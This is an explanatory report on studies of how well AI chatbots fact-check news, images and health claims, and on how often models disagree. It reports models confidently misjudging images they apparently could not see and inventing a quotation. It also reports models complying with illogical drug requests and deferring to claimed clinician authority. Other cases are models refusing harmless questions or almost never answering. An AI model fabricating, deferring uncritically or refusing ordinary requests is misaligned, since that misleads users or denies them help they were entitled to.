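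In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 results. A separate study by Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, partly overlaps with that work but tested later chatbots. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure also counts errors anywhere in an answer.

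### Full Fact's trial on live claims

Full Fact, the British fact-checking organisation, has tested chatbots on claims that were spreading at the time. From February 2026, before publishing each fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication. Some answers cited Full Fact's new articles, so at least some of the models could search the web.

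In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. It did not say how many questions it had asked, so no one can calculate an error rate. Full Fact also counted a mistake shared by several models as one error.

Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. In 14 of them, at least one model called a fake or edited image genuine. In another 10, the footage was real but models assigned it to the wrong event. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, identified Spanish football fans as protesters in Albania. In two more, ChatGPT mistook scenes from a video game and an Egyptian television series for real war footage. In the last, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and it repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. A chatbot that simply flagged images as fake more readily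 would therefore make mistakes too.

Some errors had little to do with the claim being checked. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that there were no such reports. But it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

### The Ryanair window and the Artemis II photograph

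On 10 July 2026, a window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany, and a passenger was reportedly sucked partly out before his wife and two others pulled him back. Real photographs of the damage exist, but a fake one also spread online. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* explains that the fake showed the whole window frame destroyed and broken glass on the seats, unlike the real photographs. The fake also carried SynthID, a watermark that software can detect but people can't see, which showed that someone had made it with OpenAI's tools.

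Before the article appeared, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said the picture was real. Afterwards, all three corrected themselves.

The second picture seemed to show Earth through a window of the Orion spacecraft during Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon. Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* gives three reasons to think AI produced it: the picture carried a SynthID watermark from Google's tools, it matched nothing NASA had released, and its window had five sides when Orion's have four. Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real. After the article was published, Grok and another Gemini model used it to give the right answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the picture real.

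Both fakes illustrate a real event and only the details are wrong, so a search for the event finds plenty of support. *MIC* (2026), which presents a model for spotting such mismatches, notes that the visible flaws in AI images are becoming subtler, which makes it more important to compare a picture with what is known about the place and time. Counting the sides of a window is one such check.

A watermark is good evidence that an image is AI-generated, but the models apparently didn't look for one. Full Fact's *‘Photo from Artemis II’ of moon crater with Earth in background* (2026) describes another fake. One widely shared copy had Gemini's diamond-shaped logo in plain view, yet ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro called the image genuine. Watermarks couldn't have helped with the 10 cases of real footage presented as showing a different event. For those, a fact-checker has to find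 out where the footage first appeared.

The models made far fewer errors after fact-checks were published, which suggests that the fact-checks help a great deal. They do not prevent every error, though. Grok withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani after Full Fact's article appeared, but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

### Did the trial test what people actually use?

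OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, which lets developers send questions from their own software. OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that using links to social media posts in the prompts instead of the image or video files mattered. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. X did not respond.

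OpenAI's point about links is the most important, because a model that receives a link may see only the text of the post, or nothing at all. Some of the answers read like guesses by a model that couldn't see the picture. Asked about a fake image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well these models examine uploaded images. But a model that can't see a picture should say so, and these models answered anyway. ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow matched Israeli footage from a named street in Tel Aviv, and gave a date.

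Google is right that two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest in the trial, made nine of the 39 errors, alone or with other models, including two after the fact-checks were published. Google's retest proves little, because the company ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact-checks were already online. Full Fact had found that models often corrected their answers once the fact-checks were published.

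The objection to developer access is harder to assess. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the developer API and the chatbot apps between March and May 2026. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, so there is no general reason to expect better answers in the app. But they switched web search off where they could and told Gemini not to use it, and they tested subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge. The apps may well search better or handle links differently, and Full Fact's questions depended on those abilities.

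Full Fact says it used the API because it can't tell which version of a model people get in an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies also change their models without announcing it, so even results from testing the app would apply only to the version running that day. A fairer retest would give the apps the original posts and image files while a claim is still spreading, before anyone has published a fact-check for them to find.

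## How well do they judge health claims?

Health claims can be hard to judge even when they are old and every relevant study is online. In a 2026 test on Reddit posts about cancer, the better general-purpose models caught more than 90% of the misinformation that experts had identified, but also flagged about one in six sound posts. Models did much worse with falsehoods hidden in hospital records. In the largest such test, 20 models accepted nearly half of the falsehoods.

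### What makes health claims different

Checking whether a supplement prevents heart disease means weighing many studies of unequal quality, whereas a budget document can settle whether members of Congress got a pay raise. Most health claims in circulation have some study behind them, so the kind of study matters a lot. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) uses a common ranking of evidence that puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top. Systematic reviews gather and weigh all the studies on a question, and randomised trials use chance to decide who gets the treatment. The ranking then lists reviews of cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and reviews of case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Expert opinion comes last.

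Reviewers also grade how certain the evidence is, often with a system called GRADE. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) scores AI systems against new reviews from Cochrane, which specialises in them. A good answer has to give the direction and size of the effect, how uncertain it is and why, and the known harms. A one-word verdict omits nearly all of this information. An answer is harmful if it presents weak evidence as settled, or turns an average over many patients into advice for an individual patient.

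A claim can also be true for one group of patients and false for another. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* includes the claim that trifluoperazine is safe for people with phaeochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland. Expert reviewers judged this false, although other patients can take trifluoperazine, an established antipsychotic. The models in that study had to answer "True" or "False", and neither would be correct for the broader claim "trifluoperazine is safe".

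Health guidance also changes, so a model answering from memory may repeat advice that is out of date. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 69% of the cases involving outdated guidelines. The benchmark sorts its cases by type of mistake, so the 69% is not the failure rate for ordinary questions.

A wrong verdict can injure someone. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide could replace it, which is true for some industrial uses but not for food. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months, began hallucinating and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

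### One claim, two defensible verdicts

In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) had two experts in cancer care label 400 Reddit posts as misinformation or not. One post the experts disagreed about described a laboratory experiment in which extracts of "the blessed seed" (probably black cumin) inactivated breast cancer cells. According to the post, the researchers called the results promising for preventing and treating cancer.

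Someone could reasonably call this post true. It describes an experiment and attributes the conclusion to the people who ran it, and "promising" is a modest word. If the paper exists and reports those results, every statement in the post is accurate.

But a substance can kill cancer cells in a laboratory and still be useless as a medicine, because too little of it reaches the tumour or because it also kills healthy cells. A reader with breast cancer could easily take the post as a reason to try the seed, perhaps instead of treatment. Pessianzadeh and colleagues count misleading or scientifically unsupported claims as misinformation if they may lead to harm, so "misleading" is a fair verdict by their definition.

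One verdict is about whether a study found this, and the other is about whether the seed treats cancer. A chatbot can address both questions in a paragraph, but when an experiment allows only two labels, the model has to choose which question to answer, as did the experts who set the reference verdict.

### Cancer posts and pregnancy videos

On most posts the experts did agree, and a third, an experienced oncologist, settled the rest. The final labels were 161 posts with misinformation, 235 without and 4 unclear. Pessianzadeh and colleagues then tested 21 models, which had only the post, a definition of misinformation and sometimes a few labelled examples to work from. These are some of the results:

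| Model | Examples per label | Misinformation caught | Other posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 91% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 96% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 96% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 98% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 5 | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2 | 96% | 53% |

The larger models did well, and GPT-4o, from 2024, performed about as well as models released two years later. But the published rates imply that only about 79% of the posts GPT-4o flagged contained misinformation. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, flagged more than half of the posts without misinformation, so its high catch rate is of little use.

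The way the researchers chose the posts probably explains much of this pattern. Misinformation is rare on these forums, so they first used other models to find 200 posts that those models agreed contained it and 200 that they agreed did not. The experts found only 161 cases in total, so the models were wrong about at least 39 of the first 200. GPT-4o also raised about 40 false alarms, probably mostly on the same posts. The selection left out posts on which the first models disagreed, so the 98% catch rate is likely too high. When GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash checked the remaining 133,813 posts, they agreed on only 35% of the posts that at least one of them had flagged.

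False alarms matter on a cancer forum because a patient who asks whether a supplement is worth trying may simply want to know. Nearly half of the posts that both models flagged combined a claim with a question. Reserving warnings for dangerous claims would help, but the danger is hard to judge. The two experts agreed only weakly on whether a claim's risk was low, moderate or high, and the best model's F1 score on the same task was 0.40.

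For *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) searched TikTok for 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth, and collected 409 health claims from the top videos. Clinicians labeled each claim's accuracy and harm separately, because a claim can be inaccurate but harmless, such as that eating vegetables while pregnant makes the baby smarter. A sales pitch for a "fertility cocktail" is both inaccurate and unsafe. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate, and about half as many were harmful.

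Balloli and colleagues gave four models either a single claim to check or the transcript of a whole video. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a Qwen model and MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine. The models did about 15% worse with whole transcripts, where they first had to find the doubtful sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest drop and correctly judged the accuracy of 84.2% of the videos. Calling every video accurate would have been correct about 59% of the time. MedGemma did about as well as general models of similar size, and larger Qwen models were hardly better than smaller ones.

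People who paste a whole post or transcript into a chatbot and ask if it is true are therefore giving it the harder task. They would probably get a better answer by asking about the one sentence they plan to act on.

### Hospital notes, forum posts and senior clinicians

In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and others measured how readily models accept medical falsehoods. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. In one altered note, the false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk to soothe it.

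The researchers asked 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several medical models, to identify any false information. With neutral wording, the models accepted about 32% of the falsehoods overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the Reddit myths. GPT-4o was the most robust, accepting 10.6% overall, while the small Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. The specialised medical models often did worse than the general ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted under 25%.

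Some of the gap between 46.1% and 8.9% must come from the content of the claims and not their style, because the falsehoods were different. Reddit myths have often been around for years, and the training text probably included articles debunking them. Doctors invented the errors in the hospital notes for the study and placed each one among genuine recommendations. Cold milk is also a more plausible remedy than rectal garlic, one of the Reddit myths. The comparison therefore doesn't quite show that models trust doctors more than Reddit users. Nor does it quite support the claim by Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

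A second part of the experiment is better evidence because it changed the wording of the prompt but kept the falsehood the same. The models accepted the statement almost 20 percentage points less often when the prompt added that many people supported it. They accepted it more often when the prompt added the endorsement of an experienced senior clinician, or when it warned that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. In one version, quoted in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the user claims to be the senior clinician. The appeal to authority made little difference to how often the models accepted the Reddit myths, which suggests that it works best when the model has little other information for judging the claim.

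Giving weight to a doctor's opinion is reasonable, since doctors are usually right about medicine. But anyone can type that a senior clinician agrees, and the model has no way to check. Appeals to popularity may have backfired because they often accompany bad arguments, including in the training text.

Every text in the study contained a falsehood, so the acceptance rates have the same weakness as a debunk rate. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none of the false statements, but only because it almost always refused to answer. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may accept falsehoods at a different rate.

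In a study summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2025), researchers put a made-up medical detail into patient scenarios, and chatbots went on to explain conditions and treatments that do not exist. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate significantly reduced these errors.

A model may also go along with a false claim in an instruction, even if it would answer correctly when asked about the claim directly. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that the GPT and Llama models they tested could match brand-name drugs with their generic names. They then made 50 illogical requests, including one for a note warning people that Tylenol had new side effects and telling them to take acetaminophen instead, which is the same drug. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the GPT models complied every time,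 and the most resistant model, a version of Llama designed to withhold medical advice, complied 42% of the time.

### Wikipedia, PubMed and Google as evidence

Giving a model medical literature to read seems an obvious remedy. Biswas and Uzuner, whose results on political claims appeared above, also compared sources of evidence on PubHealth, a collection of 11,832 health claims with reference verdicts from fact-checkers. Its labels are "true", "false", "mixture" and "unproven". For each claim, software searched for text that might support or contradict it and gave the model the sentences closest to it in meaning. The text came from Wikipedia, from Google results, or from 23.6 million abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical research. The models chose the right label for these shares of the claims:

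| Model | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 21% | 47% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 32% | 56% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 28% | 52% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 19% | 18% | 48% | 47% |
| Mistral Large | 42% | 44% | 49% | 49% |

Google was the best single source for all five models, and PubMed was the worst for four of them. This is probably mainly because fact-checkers deal with health claims from the news and social media, many of which are not research questions. No medical journal will have an abstract about a rumour that a city has closed its schools because of measles, but a local news site may well have an article. Google may also have returned the fact-check that the claim came from.

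Qwen 2.5 was right only 18% of the time with PubMed. Picking one of the four labels at random would be right 25% of the time, so guessing can't explain a score that low. The task was to judge whether the supplied facts supported the statement, so a model given abstracts on a related but different subject may have kept answering "unproven" about claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false.

PubMed did much better on SciFact, a collection of 1,400 scientific claims that come with evidence from research abstracts. The models were right 57% to 60% of the time with PubMed, 55% to 59% with Google and 39% to 45% with Wikipedia. These claims should suit PubMed very well, yet it did only about as well as Google. PubMed is a sensible place to look up a drug's effect on a protein, but restricting a general health fact-checker to it would be a mistake.

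Combining the three sources was a reasonably safe choice on PubHealth. It raised Phi-4's accuracy by almost four percentage points over Google alone and changed the other models' accuracy by less than two. But the software did not account for the date of the evidence, so an abstract published before a change in guidance could count as much as one published after it.

Google's advantage also depends on what is on the open web. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all of which have links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Clinics have a financial reason to publish pages about the treatments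 they sell. On such subjects, a model restricted to systematic reviews might do better than one that can search the whole web, although the PubHealth comparison did not test that.

### Accurate claims and good advice

Discussions of AI fact-checking often cite tests of medical answers, but many of these tests, including the two described here, don't measure how often a chatbot misjudges health claims. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, put 90 multiple-choice questions from a government website to four chatbots in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT, the lowest scorer, got 86%. These are good results, but the questions covered settled facts and the correct answer was always among the options. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, describes a test in which a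 fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

Health advice can pass a line-by-line fact-check and still be bad advice, because every sentence in it may be true while it omits something that matters to the person asking, who may be pregnant or taking other drugs. In October 2026, Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots. None of them suggested bromide, but he found that the answers to this and other common health questions left out important things. In the women's health test, models failed about half of the cases in which the error was missing critical information.

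No one knows how often wrong answers hurt people. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the company's platform, and users have no way to report it. The bromide case came to light because the man ended up in hospital. Someone who delays cancer treatment for a few months after a reassuring answer would probably not be counted.

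## How much do different models disagree about the same claim?

In a 2026 study by Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking website, five leading models with web search all chose the same label for only 37% of 997 claims. Most of the differences were small, such as "true" versus "mostly true", but on 3% of the claims one model chose "true" and another chose "false". On average, two of the models gave the same label about 64% of the time, somewhat less often than Snopes and PolitiFact agree with each other.

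### Five models and 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) tested five models on the 1,000 most recent suitable claims that people had submitted to Lenz's website, all from May 2026 or later. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search on. Each model received the claim, its submission date and five labels with short definitions: "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False". It had to write a few sentences of reasoning, pick a label and state its confidence from 1 to 10, and it could not abstain. The study excluded three claims because Claude returned no usable verdict.

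| Verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 365 | 37% |
| Four the same | 246 | 25% |
| Three the same | 274 | 27% |
| No majority | 112 | 11% |

On 63% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the majority or there was no majority. The two most distant verdicts were one step apart on 40% of the claims, two steps on 12%, three on 8%, and the full four steps from "True" to "False" on 3% (34 claims). Jordanov and colleagues call a gap of two or more steps substantive, and found one on 232 claims (23%).

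The 63% also depends on the number of models, because adding a model can break a unanimous result but can't create one. With only two models, it would have been between 24% and 51%, depending on the pair.

Claude Fable 5 failed to answer 145 of the 1,000 claims, and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, replaced it for those claims. The results listed under Claude Fable 5 therefore come from two models. Both models refused a claim about jailbreaking a PlayStation 4 and another about whether two plant chemicals damage a bacterium that infects citrus trees.

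### Which models agreed with each other

This table gives the share of claims on which each pair of models chose the same label. The last column gives the share of claims that a model labeled "True" or "False", the two ends of the scale.

| | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonar Deep Research | Grok 4.5 | "True" or "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 69% | 57% | 74% | 64% |
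| GPT-5.6-Sol | | 61% | 64% | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Sonar Deep Research | | | | 53% | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | | | | | 77% |

Much of the pattern comes from how often each model uses the middle labels. Gemini chose "True" or "False" for 83% of the claims and Sonar for only 43%, so they had to differ on at least 40% of the claims. They differed on 51%. Because the claims have no reference verdicts, we can't tell whether Sonar found real caveats that Gemini missed or added needless ones.

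Two models that often agree can still be far apart when they disagree. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, the online version of the study, lists 20 of the claims on which the verdicts ranged from "True" to "False". Gemini and Grok agreed more often than any other pair overall, but on 16 of these 20 claims one gave the verdict "True" and the other "False". Neither uses the middle labels much, so their disagreements are often large.

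### What the models disagreed about

Anyone could check some of the 20 claims, such as the claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran. Claude and Gemini labelled it "True", GPT and Sonar "Mostly False", and Grok "False". A user who asked only one model could have been misinformed about what the Senate had done.

Other claims depend on definitions. Gemini rated the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" as "True", while GPT and Sonar rated it "False". The right answer depends partly on whether a general ban is enough or the law must also punish people who keep slaves. The models also disagreed about whether chickens existed before chicken eggs, which depends on whether a chicken egg is one that a chicken laid or one that a chicken hatched from.

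Several claims were nearly impossible to check. One was that no lossless copy of a certain album exists, and another concerned the electrical properties of a sample of used transformer oil, which presumably vary from sample to sample. A human fact-checker would probably decline to rate these, but the models had to choose a label.

Lenz's software had also reworded every claim to remove emotional language and ambiguity. All five models got the same text, so the wording can't explain why they differed, but ordinary users don't reword their questions this way first. The rewording may also have removed important details. For example, one health claim gives the typical price of 6 to 10 sessions at clinics in Auckland without saying what the sessions are for.

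The claims differ from those that fact-checkers write about. At least three models chose the same favourable label, "True" or "Mostly True", for 63% of them, whereas PolitiFact gives such ratings to about one claim in nine. The claims also come from the users of one website, so the rates may not hold for the questions people ask chatbots in general.

All five models agreed about half the time when most of them chose "True" or "False", but only 7% of the time when most chose one of the three labels in between. Partly accurate claims are harder to judge, and the scale also contributes to the gap, because each middle label has two neighbouring labels while each end label has only one.

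The models disagreed most about health claims. They differed on 75% of the 181 health claims, and by two or more steps on 30%, compared with 54% and 13% for claims about history. This is weak evidence that models are especially inconsistent about health, because the margin of error on the 30% runs from 24% to 37%, and in an earlier version of the study health claims had slightly fewer substantive disagreements than average (29% against 34%). History had the least disagreement in both versions.

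### Krippendorff's alpha

The share of identical labels is easy to understand but has two weaknesses. It counts a gap of one step the same as a gap of four, and it includes agreement that would have happened by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, and its version for ordered scales also gives more weight to wider gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

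α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce if the raters used each label as often as they actually did.

Suppose two models label 100 claims "true" or "false" and differ on 10 of them. If half of all the labels are "true", two labels drawn at random would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If 90% of the labels are "true", two random labels would differ only 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. The models differ on 10 claims in both cases, but in the second case chance alone would have produced most of the agreement.

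The five models' verdicts had an alpha of 0.77. By convention, researchers rely on labels if alpha is at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Jordanov and colleagues conclude that the models are not interchangeable, which is reasonable, but the substantive gaps on 23% of claims are better evidence for this than an alpha 0.03 below a conventional threshold.

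Alpha is as high as 0.77 because most of the gaps were small. If we count every difference equally, the published figures imply an alpha of only about 0.47. Alpha measures agreement, not accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that classified students' mistakes also had an alpha of 0.77 with each other, but they agreed much less with people.

### Does disagreement prove that the models are often wrong?

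Jordanov and colleagues argue that disagreement sets a lower bound on error. If exactly one label is right for each claim, models that chose different labels can't all be right. The assumption most favourable to the models is that the most common label is always the right one. In that case there is one error on each claim where four models agreed, two where three agreed, and three where there was no majority:

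246 × 1 + 274 × 2 + 112 × 3 = 1,130

The five models gave 4,985 verdicts on the 997 claims, so at least 23% of the verdicts were wrong. The true figure would be higher if the majority was sometimes wrong or if all five models made the same error. Shared errors are quite possible, since two models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong.

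The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that only one label can be right is doubtful. A claim that is accurate apart from a small omission could be "True" or "Mostly True", and Snopes and PolitiFact chose different labels for the congressional pay raise though they agreed on the facts. If two neighbouring labels are defensible for every claim, a verdict must be wrong only when the verdicts are at least two steps apart. That happened on 232 claims, so the lower bound falls to 232 wrong verdicts, or 4.7%. If one label is best but the labels on both sides of it are also acceptable, a verdict must be wrong only on the 109 claims with a gap of three or four steps, and the lower bound is 2.2%.

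The disagreement between models puts a lower bound on their error that ranges from 2% to 23%, depending on how strictly one reads the labels. That can't support the conclusion by Jordanov and colleagues that a significant amount of error is certain, and they acknowledge that some claims may fit more than one label. The lower bound doesn't show that the models are accurate either, since they could agree on every claim and be wrong about all of them. Comparisons with reference verdicts are much better evidence of how often models make mistakes.

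Lenz also has a commercial interest in the result. Jordanov is its chief executive, and people have more reason to use a fact-checking service if they think a single chatbot is unreliable. But the company has published its code, the claims and every model's verdict, so anyone can check the calculations.

### The models' confidence

The models were very confident, giving scores of 9 or 10 on 76% of their answers. Average confidence ranged from 8.2 for Claude to 9.5 for Gemini. The alpha for confidence was only 0.44, partly because the scores varied so little. Small differences lower alpha a lot in that case, as in the example where 90% of the labels were "true". But some differences were large, with two models' scores at least three points apart on 21% of the claims.

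Claude gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 on half of the claims and Gemini on 96%, so a score of 9 means different things from different models. Gemini also gave the lowest possible score, 1, on 24 claims, but labelled them all "True" or "False". It probably used 1 by mistake to mean complete certainty, as on a scale from 0 to 1.

The five models were less likely to differ substantively on a claim when they were all highly confident. On the 451 claims where all five rated their confidence 9 or 10, 3% had a substantive gap. On the other 546 claims, the rate works out at about 40%. There were no substantive gaps where all five gave a 10. According to the study's abstract, however, confidence is not a reliable indicator of whether the models will agree.

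Claude's score alone would have given a useful, though imperfect, warning that another model might disagree. Most of the low scores came from Claude, whose score was 8 or lower on 495 of those 546 claims. The published counts imply a substantive gap on at least a third of the claims where Claude's score was 8 or lower, and on at most 13% of the rest. Gemini's scores varied too little to be much use for this. Jordanov and colleagues recognise the link between low scores and disagreement, but they seem too pessimistic in saying that it appears only when the models' scores are taken together, which is no help to someone using one chatbot.

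### The first version and its critics

The first version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), published in May, used 1,000 different claims and older models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which also searches the web. The models had to choose one of four labels, which the prompt did not define, without explaining their answers.

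| | Version 1.0 (May 2026) | Version 1.1 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Four, undefined | Five, defined |
| Models with web search | Two of five | All five |
| Any disagreement | 67% | 63% |
| Two or more steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| "True" against "False" | 21% | 3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha for verdicts | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The first version drew a lot of criticism in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a discussion that Jordanov started on the forum Hacker News under the name kostaj. The labels were "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False", and one reader pointed out that a claim can be both misleading and true. The models may have agreed about the facts and differed only over what "misleading" means.

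Simon Willison, a software developer, gave the example of a claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. A model without web search can't check this, so the only sensible answer is that it can't tell, but the prompt didn't allow that answer. Jordanov replied that he had tried an "Abstain" label and dropped it because some models seemed to use it to avoid hard questions. That is a poor reason to remove it, since declining to answer is often the right response to a hard question. Another reader objected that no one had asked the same model twice, so some of the disagreement could be random variation in each model's answers.

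Version 1.1 addressed several of these complaints. It defined the labels, replaced "Misleading" with "Mixed" and "Mostly False", turned on web search for every model and asked for reasoning before the verdict. But it still doesn't let models abstain, and it still ran each claim only once per model.

Disagreement between "True" and "False" fell from 21% to 3%, but too much else changed between the versions to identify the cause, and Lenz warns against comparing the numbers. The extra label may explain part of the fall, since it gives models one more alternative to "True" and "False" when they are uncertain. Web search probably helped too. In the first version, giving Gemini 3 Pro search changed its label on 25% of the claims. One of the claims, that Volodymyr Zelensky had been nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize, was correct according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. Both models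 with search labelled it "True", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini without search labelled it "False".

Models with search still disagreed. The two in the first version, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonar Pro, chose the same label for only 58% of the claims.

### Do human fact-checkers agree more?

The 63% figure exaggerates how much less consistent the models are than professionals, because it comes from comparing five models at once, while most studies of fact-checkers compare two organisations. On average, two of Lenz's models chose the same label 64% of the time. Snopes and PolitiFact did so for about 75% of the claims that Lee and colleagues could properly match.

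This comparison is rough. Most of the claims that Snopes and PolitiFact check are false, which makes identical ratings more likely. The two sites can also read each other's work. When PolitiFact rated a claim about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine, for example, it cited an article that Snopes had published three days earlier. But identical ratings are less likely because Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks and the two often word a claim differently, whereas the models all received the same text and labels.

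Measures that correct for chance give a similar picture. Cohen's kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and its usual form counts all differences equally. In a 2017 working paper, Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 between PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*. Jordanov cites a kappa of 0.62 for the people who labelled the claims in AVeriTeC. The closest equivalent for the Lenz models is the 0.47 above, which is somewhat lower than both. Choosing between neighbouring labels is hard for anyone, and the journalism institute Poynter (2017) calls assigning a rating an editorial method, not a scientific one.

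The gap between how much people disagree with each other and how much models do may be wider when the question is simply whether a claim is more true than false. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction in 749 pairs. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets with several replies linking to professional fact-checks, and found 98% agreement on whether the tweet was misleading. That figure may be too high, because two replies could link to the same article. In the Lenz study, at least one model leaned towards true and another towards false on somewhere between 11% and 23% of the claims.

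But five models have more chances to contradict each other than two organisations do, and Lee and colleagues set aside pairs in which the fact-checkers had focused on different parts of a claim. No one has done the same for Lenz's claims. Doing so would probably remove some of the contradictions, like the one about chickens and eggs.

An exercise by Markowitz and colleagues is closer in design to the Lenz study. The four researchers each checked the same 10 statements by Donald Trump without looking at published fact-checks, and could answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". They all agreed on eight. On the other two, three answered "false" and the fourth thought the statement was false but the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The researchers agreed far more than the models did, but their test was also easier, with only 10 statements, all of which professional fact-checkers had already found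 at least partly false.

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models assessed the same set of AI-written checks of biomedical claims. Agreement among the four was low on every question, and one of the models agreed very little with either student about whether the verdicts were correct. The best test would be to have several professional fact-checkers label Lenz's claims using the same five definitions. Lenz says it is looking into having people label them, which would also provide the missing reference verdicts.

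### Other studies of disagreement between models

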